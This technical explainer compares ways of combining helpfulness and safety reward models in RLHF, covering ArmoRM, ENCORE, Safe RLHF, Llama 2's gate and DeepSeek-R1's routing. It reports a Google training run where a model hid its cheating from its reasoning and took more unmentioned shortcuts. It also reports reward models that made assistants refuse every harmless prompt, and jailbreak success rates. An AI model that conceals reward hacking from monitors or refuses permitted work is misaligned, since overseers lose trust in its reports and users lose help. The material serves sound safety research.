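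Suppose there are only two heads, for helpfulness and safety, and ignore the correction for length. For a request for bomb instructions, the gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8. Full instructions that score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety then get a total of 0.26, while a refusal that scores 0.2 and 0.95 gets 0.80. For the question about killing a frozen process, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1. An explanation that scores 0.9 for helpfulness then gets 0.84 even if the safety head wrongly gives it only 0.3, while a refusal with the same scores as before gets about 0.28.

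The gating network can therefore limit the damage from a poor safety head on harmless prompts. But it sets the weights from the prompt alone. If an assistant adds something dangerous to its answer to an innocent question, the safety head may give the response a low score but have too little weight to lower the combined score much.

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall and 92.2 on safety, compared with 83.6 and 87.8 for the single-score model it was built on. The paper doesn't report a version with fixed weights, so the gains could come from the gating network or from the extra training data.

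### Whether the heads match their names

A head called "safety" is useful for checking a reward model only if it measures safety. In an informal audit posted online, ArmoRM scored 1,600 responses from Anthropic's preference data. The reported rank correlation was 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness heads, and 0.86 between the safety and honesty heads.

The second figure is doubtful. The audit lists harmlessness, engagement and relevance among the heads, but ArmoRM has no heads with those names, so the audit may have labelled the wrong output "safety". The first figure is more believable because both names match real ArmoRM heads and correct answers are usually more helpful.

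Even a real correlation of 0.94 would not prove that a head is mislabeled, since different quantities, such as height and weight, can be correlated. Combining helpfulness with safety requires the heads to give different scores to responses where the two standards conflict, such as clear instructions for making a bomb, and an average over ordinary conversations includes few of those.

However, correlated heads make the weights harder to interpret. If the gating network gives safety 5% and honesty 30%, and the two scores nearly always rise together, the 5% is a poor guide to how much an unsafe answer loses. Not every model with several heads has this problem. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a five-score reward model for software agents in which no two scores have a correlation above 0.47.

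In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the directions in ArmoRM's internal activations that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarity between pairs of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, so no pair pointed in opposing directions. A reward model with a single score gave a similar range, 0.534 to 0.917, so ArmoRM's separate heads don't seem to have made the qualities much more distinct inside the network.

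### Safety rules with noisy ratings

Unreliable training labels can also make heads unreliable. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as one against discrimination. For each rule, they measured how often the response people preferred had the higher rating. They also measured the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all possible ratings are equally common.

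Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's data, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and $\tau$ is 2 by default, so a rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. The weights are the same for every prompt and need no training.

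The researchers compared these weights with equal weights and with a gating network like ArmoRM's, using the same ten heads. They also trained an ordinary single-score model from the same starting point. DoNotAnswer in the table is a set of questions that an assistant should refuse.

| Method | DoNotAnswer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | All safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 80.8% | 100% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
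| Equal weights | 79.4% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 77.2% | 98.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 98.1% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Nearly all of ENCORE's lead comes from DoNotAnswer. The gating network did slightly better on harmless prompts, but it beat equal weights by only half a point overall. This is a weak test of gating because all ten heads score safety, with no helpfulness head to weigh against them.

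Low entropy doesn't always mean that a rule is good. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so ENCORE would give it the most weight, even though it can't distinguish any two responses. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows that a rule gets almost no weight in training if it doesn't rate better responses higher, and doesn't address entropy. The correlation is still striking, but it comes from ten rules and should be checked again for any new set.

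Another approach is to choose different rules for each comparison. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with 100 safety rules and, for each pair of responses, picked the five on which the two differed most, favoring rules relevant to the prompt. Choosing rules this way requires a pair of responses, so they used the method to label training data and then trained an ordinary reward model on the labels.

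### Compared with two separate models

None of these papers compares its design with separate helpfulness and safety models trained on the same data, so the evidence on interference is indirect. InternLM2's small gain on harmlessness suggests that an instruction does little to reduce interference. ArmoRM avoids one form of it because its heads share a frozen network, so training one head can't change another. However, each head can use only what the frozen network already represents.

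InternLM2's and ArmoRM's designs both avoid the need to keep a second reward model in memory. But to score a response for both helpfulness and safety, a model that takes instructions, like InternLM2's, has to process the response twice, while a model with several heads, like ArmoRM, produces all its scores in one pass. ArmoRM also took little compute to train, since its heads needed only a CPU and its gating network a single graphics card.

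CSRM is the easiest to adapt to new rules, because the developer can edit the policy without collecting labels or retraining the reward model. The assistant still needs retraining, since the reward model only affects it during training. Some of DynaBench's policies were also too long for CSRM's input, so the researchers had to select the 20 most relevant categories for each conversation. With ArmoRM, a developer could relabel the safety data and refit the safety head without changing the other 18 heads, but would probably have to retrain the gating network afterwards.

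ArmoRM's weighting is also the easiest of the learned ones to inspect. For any response, a developer can look at the 19 scores and their weights to see which contributed most. InternLM2's reward model outputs a single number, so a developer can't see how much each standard contributed to it.

Reading the weights doesn't show why a head gave its score, though. Nadaf ranked the parts of ArmoRM's network by how much each appeared to add to the final score, then by how much the score changed when that part's activations were swapped with those from another response. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027, although the test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. With two separate models and a written formula, a developer can likewise see how the scores combine but not why each model gave its score.

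## Collecting labels and training the two models

A developer who chooses two separate models has to decide what to ask the labellers, which comparisons to train each model on and which loss to use. These choices affect accuracy, but they also determine, for example, whether a safety score of zero means anything and whether the safety model learns to rate a refusal as the best reply to every prompt.

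### What the labellers judge

Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts. For each prompt, they saw two responses, sampled from different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness to make them more varied. The annotators picked one and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating was "negligibly better" or unsure.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels in separate tasks. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well a response did what the user asked. For safety, they had different guidelines, including an instruction to focus on adversarial prompts. Each pair of responses therefore has only one of the two judgements, and the two datasets contain different kinds of prompts.

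For the safety task, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and only 18% of the pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. Touvron and colleagues left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response.

That is reasonable for bomb instructions but less obvious for milder cases. An annotator might well prefer a thorough answer with one careless sentence to a refusal that offers nothing else. Because such pairs are removed, the safe response wins every remaining comparison between a safe and an unsafe one. This gives the safety model a clean signal, but no examples of a violation so minor that the useful answer was still preferable. The rule that combines the scores has to handle those cases.

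*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected helpfulness and safety judgements on the same pairs of responses. Crowdworkers first labelled each response, read together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The workers then ranked the responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.

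To test whether this separation helped, the researchers also had workers give a single overall preference between responses from the first round of training. Workers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on the overall preference. All three figures are low, since random choices between two responses would agree half the time. Asking separate questions increased the margin above 50% by about 60% for helpfulness and 40% for safety.

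The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves. They agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements and with fewer than 80% of the overall ones. They only accepted batches of separate judgements that reached 90%, which makes the first figure less impressive.

Two workers can agree that one response is more useful and the other is safer, and still disagree about which matters more. This, rather than carelessness, probably explains some of the extra disagreement about overall preferences. Asking separate questions leaves that disagreement unresolved and moves the decision from the workers to whoever designs the combination rule.

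Separate questions are also harder to explain. Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that workers might struggle with the artificial split between helpfulness and safety, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the two rankings. They tested roughly 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of an answer key.

When instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked replies to requests about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

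### Which comparisons train which model

Meta's two datasets came from different kinds of prompts, so a model trained on only one would get few prompts of the other kind. Meta tried different mixtures and trained each model on some of both. It trained the helpfulness model on its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal amounts of data from safety comparisons and open-source datasets. It trained the safety model mostly on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and helpfulness data made up the other 10%.

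Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. This is probably because annotators have little reason to prefer one safe response over another on safety grounds, so they choose the clearer or more useful one. A model trained only on safety comparisons learns little about judging clarity or usefulness. Pairs of safe responses make up nearly half of Meta's safety data, and they include those that compare a safe answer with an unnecessary refusal.

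The final safety model still ranked only 56.9% of these pairs correctly, not much better than chance. Because of the mixture, the safety score also partly measures helpfulness, so adding the two scores gives helpfulness slightly more influence than its weight suggests.

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 pairs to 249,356. As the assistant improved, annotators marked more pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure and fewer as "significantly better", so a typical comparison became less informative. Meta trained for only one pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

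### Meta's changes to the loss

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Meta had recorded the strength of each preference, so it added a margin $m$ that depends on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

In the larger of the two versions that Meta tested, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest preference. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 points more than the other. The loss is still 0.13 for the weakest preference, but it is 1.31 for "significantly better" and falls to 0.13 only when the gap reaches 5 points.

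This margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The margin had a more visible effect on the scores, which split into a high cluster and a low cluster. Using a margin for only one of the two reward models is therefore likely to give their scores different spreads. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution.

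Meta trained the safety model to rank pairs and added an auxiliary loss that trains it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The threshold in the last row of the table is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which corresponds to a score of zero before the sigmoid.

| Meta's safety test set | Without the auxiliary loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe response preferred to unsafe one | 93.0% | 94.3% |
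| Accuracy, both responses safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe responses that score below the threshold | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The auxiliary loss hardly changed the rankings, but it cut the share of unsafe responses that scored above the threshold from 27% to under 10%. The reduction matters a great deal if the combination rule compares the safety score with a fixed threshold.

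However, a model could also catch more unsafe responses by scoring all responses lower, including safe ones. The accuracy figures can't rule this out because they depend only on the order of the scores, so a developer also needs the share of safe responses that fall below the threshold.

### A loss that gives zero a meaning

Dai and colleagues derive a loss that combines ranking with classification. Their safety model outputs a cost $C(x,y)$, which is a safety score with its sign reversed, so higher means more harmful. For a pair in which workers judged $y_h$ more harmful than $y_l$, the ranking part is the Bradley–Terry loss on the costs:

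$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big)$$

This has the usual weakness that adding a constant to both costs changes nothing. To fix the level, Dai and colleagues imagine a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. Any unsafe response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that judgement is

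$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

For a safe response the order reverses. Now $y_0$ is the more harmful of the two, with probability

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y_0) - C(x,y)\big) = \sigma\big(-C(x,y)\big)$$

If $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, both cases become $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$. The full loss adds one such term for each response in the pair:

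$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The safe/unsafe labels thus act as comparisons with a response $y_0$ that nobody has to write. Because $y_0$ has a cost of zero for every prompt, costs can be compared between prompts.

Suppose both responses are unsafe and have costs of 3 and 1. The ranking term is 0.13 and the classification terms are 0.05 and 0.31, so the loss is 0.49. Subtracting 4 from both costs gives −1 and −3. The ranking term is still 0.13, but both unsafe responses now have negative costs, which classify them as safe, so the loss rises to 4.49.

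Safe RLHF needs this fixed zero because it limits the average cost during training and adjusts the weight on safety to enforce that limit. The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first of three rounds, but only about 85% in the next two. From the second round, the researchers added prompts they had written to draw harmful responses from the current assistant, which may have made classification harder.

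They also tried using an ordinary safety classifier as the source of the cost, but the resulting assistant improved much less on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. Their explanation is that the rankings show the assistant which direction to move in, while the labels show where the boundary between safe and unsafe is. A classifier isn't directly trained to distinguish a mildly unsafe response from a terrible one, so it may not reward an assistant for making a terrible answer less bad.

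### DeepSeek's two kinds of label

DeepSeek nevertheless used a classifier for R1's safety model, while training its helpfulness model on pairs. The helpfulness labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses randomly labelled "Response A" or "Response B", because language models can favour whichever response comes first. The developers averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths across the dataset, so the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

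Meta kept its closest pairs and gave them a margin of zero, while DeepSeek threw such pairs away. Discarding them removes a lot of noise, but it also removes examples of fine distinctions, which become more common as an assistant improves. Using V3 as the judge makes labels cheap and consistent, but the reward model can learn any mistaken preference V3 has, other than those for position and length.

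For safety, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It trained the safety model pointwise, on one response at a time. The standard loss for such labels is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for a safe response with score $r$ and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ for an unsafe one. These are the classification terms in the cost-model loss with the sign of the score reversed, so zero is again the boundary between safe and unsafe.

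Pointwise labels have an advantage when both responses are safe. An annotator who compares an explanation of how to kill a frozen process with a refusal has to prefer one, and a cautious annotator may pick the refusal. With pointwise labels, the annotator marks both as "safe", and an accurate classifier gives them similar scores.

The disadvantage is that the labels also treat a bare refusal and a safe partial answer alike. If somebody asks for help with a dangerous experiment, a response that explains the danger and suggests a harmless alternative would probably get about the same score as "I can't help with that". In R1's training, responses to prompts in the safety set get only a safety score, so there is no helpfulness score to separate the two.

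### What each model reads

Llama 2's reward models take the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the response as input. R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer, so its developers had to decide whether to give the graders that reasoning.

DeepSeek gave its two reward models different inputs. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, because that is the part meant to be useful to the user and because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content there. This makes sense if users can see the reasoning, since bomb instructions are as dangerous there as in the final answer.

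But a low safety score for harmful reasoning also gives the trained model an incentive to change its written reasoning, which may not change what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. It gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

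*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

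In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have increased anyway.

Google's run concerned shortcuts, whereas R1's safety model checks for harmful content, so the same thing may not happen to the same degree. Removing text that is itself harmful is also an improvement. But a model may need to write about danger to recognise it, for instance by working out what a list of chemicals could make before deciding whether to refuse. Marking down such reasoning could discourage the step that leads to a good decision, and leave less for anyone monitoring the model to read.

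A developer can avoid this by having the safety model score only the final answer. A separate filter that doesn't contribute to the reward could keep harmful reasoning away from users.

### Too few bad refusals

Mu and colleagues had a different problem, which began with the labels and became visible only after reinforcement learning. They trained a baseline assistant on human safety labels to compare with their own method, which scores responses against written rules. Their prompts included requests the assistant should refuse and harmless ones it should answer, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence. For each prompt, experienced annotators collected four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. On a request for criminal advice, a perfect refusal would get a 7, a wordy one less, and a response containing the forbidden content a 1.

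The researchers added these ratings to a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons and trained a single reward model on the combined data. The assistant they trained with this reward model had a perfect safety score but also refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

The annotators' instructions called for varied responses but didn't specify how often a harmless prompt should come with a badly rated refusal. Only about a third of the harmless prompts had one. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer. Since a refusal is easy to write and works for any prompt, the assistant could earn little extra reward by doing anything else.

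Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests and probably few refusals, so almost everything the model learned about refusals probably came from that 1%. Checking the overall proportion of safety data would not have exposed the problem.

To fix it, the researchers wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every harmless prompt, they replaced one of the imperfect responses with a refusal from the list, then retrained the reward model. The new assistant no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation, the largest model produced no unsafe responses but still refused about 15% of harmless prompts. An assistant trained only on helpfulness data refused about 2% and gave unsafe responses about 6% of the time.

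A separate safety model is at least as vulnerable to this kind of imbalance, because most of its training data is safety data. The 10% helpfulness data that Meta mixes in offers some protection if it includes comparisons in which an unhelpful refusal lost. Adding badly rated refusals would not work for a pointwise safety model like DeepSeek's, because refusing a harmless request is safe and the correct label would still be "safe". With such a model, the penalty for needless refusals has to come from the helpfulness score or from the rule that combines the two scores.

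Mu and colleagues discovered the fault only after a full PPO run. Testing the reward model directly takes little compute and would have revealed it earlier. A developer can score a helpful answer and a refusal for each of a set of harmless prompts, then compare the average scores. In the faulty reward model, the two averages were nearly equal.

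## Sending each prompt to one of the two scores

The simplest way to turn two scores into one reward is to use only one of them for each response. Meta did this for Llama 2 and DeepSeek did it for R1, both mainly through routing, which means choosing the score based on the prompt. Routing has no weights to tune, but training then depends on how well the prompts are sorted.

### Llama 2's piecewise rule

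A piecewise rule uses different formulas for different cases. The rule that Touvron and colleagues give for Llama 2 has two:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a tagged prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A tagged prompt is one that Meta marked in advance as likely to draw an unsafe response.

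On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score. On any other prompt, a gate on the response's safety score decides which score to use. The reward is the safety score if it is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then applies the logit and whitens the results, which rescales them across the batch, before subtracting the KL penalty.

Suppose the assistant writes four responses to a request for bomb instructions, with these invented scores:

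| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vague instructions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Explanation of the danger, with a safe alternative | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

If the prompt has a tag, the bare refusal ranks first because its safety score is slightly higher. The explanation would be more useful, but its extra helpfulness doesn't count. If Meta had missed the tag, the gate would still catch the full instructions, but the vague ones would pass it and rank first by a wide margin.

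Meta's labels may reduce the advantage of bare refusals. Its guidelines describe a good response as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and then gives further information if possible, so a safety model trained on comparisons made with them could well score such a response above a bare refusal. But Meta's safety model was barely better than chance at ranking two safe responses, so it rewards the fuller answer over the refusal only weakly, if at all.

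Touvron and colleagues also compared two versions of the assistant, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The version trained with them scored higher for safety on the safety test set and about the same for helpfulness on the helpfulness test set. This result is reassuring about helpfulness on ordinary prompts, but it is weak evidence about helpfulness on tagged prompts, where the rule does not use the helpfulness score. In one of their examples, a user asks for a scam email. An early version of the assistant wrote one, while the final version refused, explained why scams are wrong and recommended honest communication.

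### How well the gate works

At a threshold of 0.15, the gate has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. A recall of 0.55 means that out of 1,000 unsafe responses, the gate flags 550 and misses 450. A precision of 0.89 means that 89% of the responses it flags are unsafe, so along with those 550 it also flags about 68 safe ones.

This is a cautious setting. With a threshold of 0.5, the same safety model would catch about 90% of unsafe responses but would presumably also flag many more safe ones. Meta doesn't report the precision at 0.5 or compare assistants trained with different thresholds.

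The safety test set is also a poor guide to what the gate does in training. The gate changes nothing on tagged prompts, because the safety score is already the reward there. It can change the reward only on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses are much rarer.

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of what happens then. About 44% of the responses in its safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, there are about 1,270 safe responses for every 1,000 unsafe ones, and flagging 68 of them is a false-positive rate of about 5%. Now assume that 1% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe. Out of 100,000 responses, the gate would sort them like this:

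| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 550 | 4,950 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 94,050 |

The gate's precision falls from 89% to 10%. If every prompt in one of Meta's PPO batches of 512 responses were untagged, the gate would catch about three unsafe responses and flag about 25 safe ones.

The real precision is probably higher than this, because most of the safe responses in Meta's test set answer prompts written to provoke unsafe ones. A response to an ordinary prompt, such as a bread recipe, is much less likely to get a safety score below 0.15. If the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts were 0.5%, precision would be 53%. A developer can measure the precision by scoring a large sample of responses to untagged prompts and having people check the flagged ones.

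False alarms can greatly reduce a safe response's reward. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.85 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14 instead of 0.85. After the logit, its reward is −1.8 instead of 1.7. These errors probably cluster around subjects such as medicines and weapons, so the assistant would learn to be evasive about those subjects.

The recall of 55% could also get worse during training, since it was measured on a fixed set of responses and the assistant keeps changing. Unsafe responses that pass the gate keep their full helpfulness scores, so training makes them more common. Meta regularly retrains the safety model on new responses, which should limit this problem. The rule also doesn't reward improvements in safety above the threshold. On an untagged prompt, two responses with the same helpfulness score get the same reward even if their safety scores are 0.16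 and 0.99.

The gate can even raise a reward. A response to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with the same helpfulness score gets 0.05. This probably does little harm, because both rewards are near the bottom of the range.

### DeepSeek-R1's simpler rule

*DeepSeek-R1* describes routing prompts by dataset, without a gate. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset of 66,000 questions or a safety dataset of 12,000, and only that dataset's reward model supplies the preference score. Fixed rules grade mathematics, coding, science and logic problems, because their answers can be checked. R1 also receives rewards for correct formatting and for reasoning in the right language, whichever reward model is in use.

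This rule doesn't check the safety of answers to prompts from the helpfulness dataset. If the bomb request had been put in that dataset by mistake, the full instructions would get the highest score, 0.95.

In return, a false alarm can't lower the reward for a good answer to an ordinary question. The rule also suits GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. In R1's training, one reward model scores all of those responses, so the two reward models don't need to use the same scale. Under Llama 2's rule, one response to an untagged prompt can get a helpfulness score while another gets a safety score.

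### R1's safety results

DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, using GPT-4o as the judge. It then combined such questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, instructions designed to get around safety training. In the table, "refused" covers only mechanical or irrelevant refusals. A response that acknowledged the risk and gave suitable warnings counted as safe.

| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
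|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

Risk control is a separate system that looks for keywords in the user's question and sends any conversation that contains them to DeepSeek-V3 for review. It accounts for most of the safety of DeepSeek's official service, but it isn't part of R1. The rows without risk control are therefore the relevant ones for training, and in those rows R1 is less safe than V3, especially against jailbreaks.

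R1 has a low refusal rate, although its rule doesn't reward helpfulness on safety prompts and so might be expected to make it refuse constantly. Perhaps 400 training steps with these rewards were too few to produce frequent refusals, or perhaps the safety model, which was trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, scores refusals and careful answers about equally.

R1 also did worse than V3 across six public safety benchmarks, averaging 85.9% to V3's 91.5% without risk control. The biggest gap was on HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0% and V3 67.0%. DeepSeek attributes this to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. But R1's HarmBench score rose to 58.0% when its reasoning was hidden, so much of the gap came from the reasoning, even though the safety reward model had graded it during training.

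Tests by other researchers disagree about whether R1 is less safe than V3. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both full-size models on 3,100 risky cases in Chinese and English. Averaged over four categories of risk, R1's unsafe rate was 22.5% in Chinese and 62.2% in English, compared with 9.3% and 12.9% for V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe. But in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused risky questions nearly 8 percentage points more often than V3, and neither model gave many harmful answers.

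Jailbreak results are just as inconsistent. Ying and colleagues found that V3 was usually easier to jailbreak than R1, with success rates of 95% to 100% in many categories, whereas DeepSeek's own tests put V3 at 36.4%. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later versions, and jailbreaks scored 66.7% against V3 and 39.6% against R1, while the two models did about equally badly on direct harmful requests. The results clearly depend a lot on the choice of attacks and judges.

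*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) found unsafe responses to 11.98% of 1,260 prompts for R1 and 1.19% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The version of R1 tested was a smaller, 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples generated with R1. These results don't bear on routing, because DeepSeek trained that model without reinforcement learning and no reward model graded its responses.

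None of these tests isolates the effect of the routing rule. R1 and V3 differ in much more than how DeepSeek combined their scores, including the long reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. DeepSeek reports that the final training stage raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6%, but it gives no safety results for the checkpoint from just before that stage. A proper test would train that checkpoint again with another combination rule and compare harm and refusals.

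### A smaller experiment with routing

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, came closer to such a test. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, using GRPO. On harmless prompts the reward came from a general preference model. On harmful ones it came from a moderation classifier, which rates a response for several kinds of harm. If $m$ is the highest of those ratings, the safety reward was

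$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This routing gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions than using the general-purpose preference model on every prompt. The researchers didn't compare routing with a weighted sum or a gate, so the result doesn't show that it beats either one.

They also tried training on harmful prompts alone, but the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became shorter and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Kim and colleagues point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could satisfy a safety reward by replying that cocktails are sweet. Including harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward encourages the model to keep reasoning about what the user wants.

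### How developers make the tags

Both DeepSeek and Kim et al. tagged prompts by data source and used the safety reward for prompts from collections of harmful requests. This takes almost no extra work, but every prompt in a collection gets the same tag. Kim et al.'s examples of harmful prompts include a request for the best way to beat up somebody bigger and stronger. A good reply could explain how to avoid the fight, but their safety reward gives that reply and a bare refusal the same score of 1 if the classifier rates both as low in harm.

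People can also tag prompts one at a time. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that they believed would draw unsafe responses and recorded a risk category for each. Meta reused these prompts in reinforcement learning, so many of Llama 2's tags probably came from the annotators. A tag from the annotators mainly records what the writer was trying to do, and a prompt meant to provoke the assistant may still be a fairly innocent question.

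A classifier, such as a guard model, can tag far more prompts than people can. But it needs a threshold, and two nearly identical prompts on either side of it will get different rewards. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which a prompt classifier decided whether training rewarded safer or *less* safe responses. The aim was to make harmful responses blatant enough for a separate filter to catch. Harm increased in three of the four models tested, and helpfulness fell in all four. This shows how much can depend on a prompt classifier, but it isn't evidence against ordinary routing, which never rewards a response for being unsafe.

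### What a wrong tag does

If a developer wrongly tags a harmless prompt as safety-related, such as the question about killing a frozen process, training no longer rewards the assistant for answering it well. Training also teaches the assistant to refuse if the safety model wrongly scores a helpful answer as unsafe.

If a developer fails to tag a dangerous prompt, training rewards the assistant for complying. Llama 2's gate catches some of the resulting responses, about half if its measured recall holds for them, but R1's rule catches none.

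The assistant is given the text of each prompt but not its tag, so a tagging error can also affect how it responds to other prompts with similar wording. A few errors may therefore have a disproportionate effect. If 5% of R1's safety prompts were harmless, that would be only 600 prompts, compared with 66,000 in the helpfulness dataset. But most of those 600 would probably sound dangerous, and training on them could make the assistant refuse other harmless requests that sound dangerous.

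Meta found that applying context distillation to ordinary helpfulness prompts, as if they were dangerous, made responses worse and caused more false refusals. Context distillation puts a safety instruction in front of a prompt, collects the assistant's more cautious response and then trains the assistant to give that response without the instruction. Meta therefore restricted the technique to adversarial prompts, and even there it kept the new response only if it got a higher safety score than the original.

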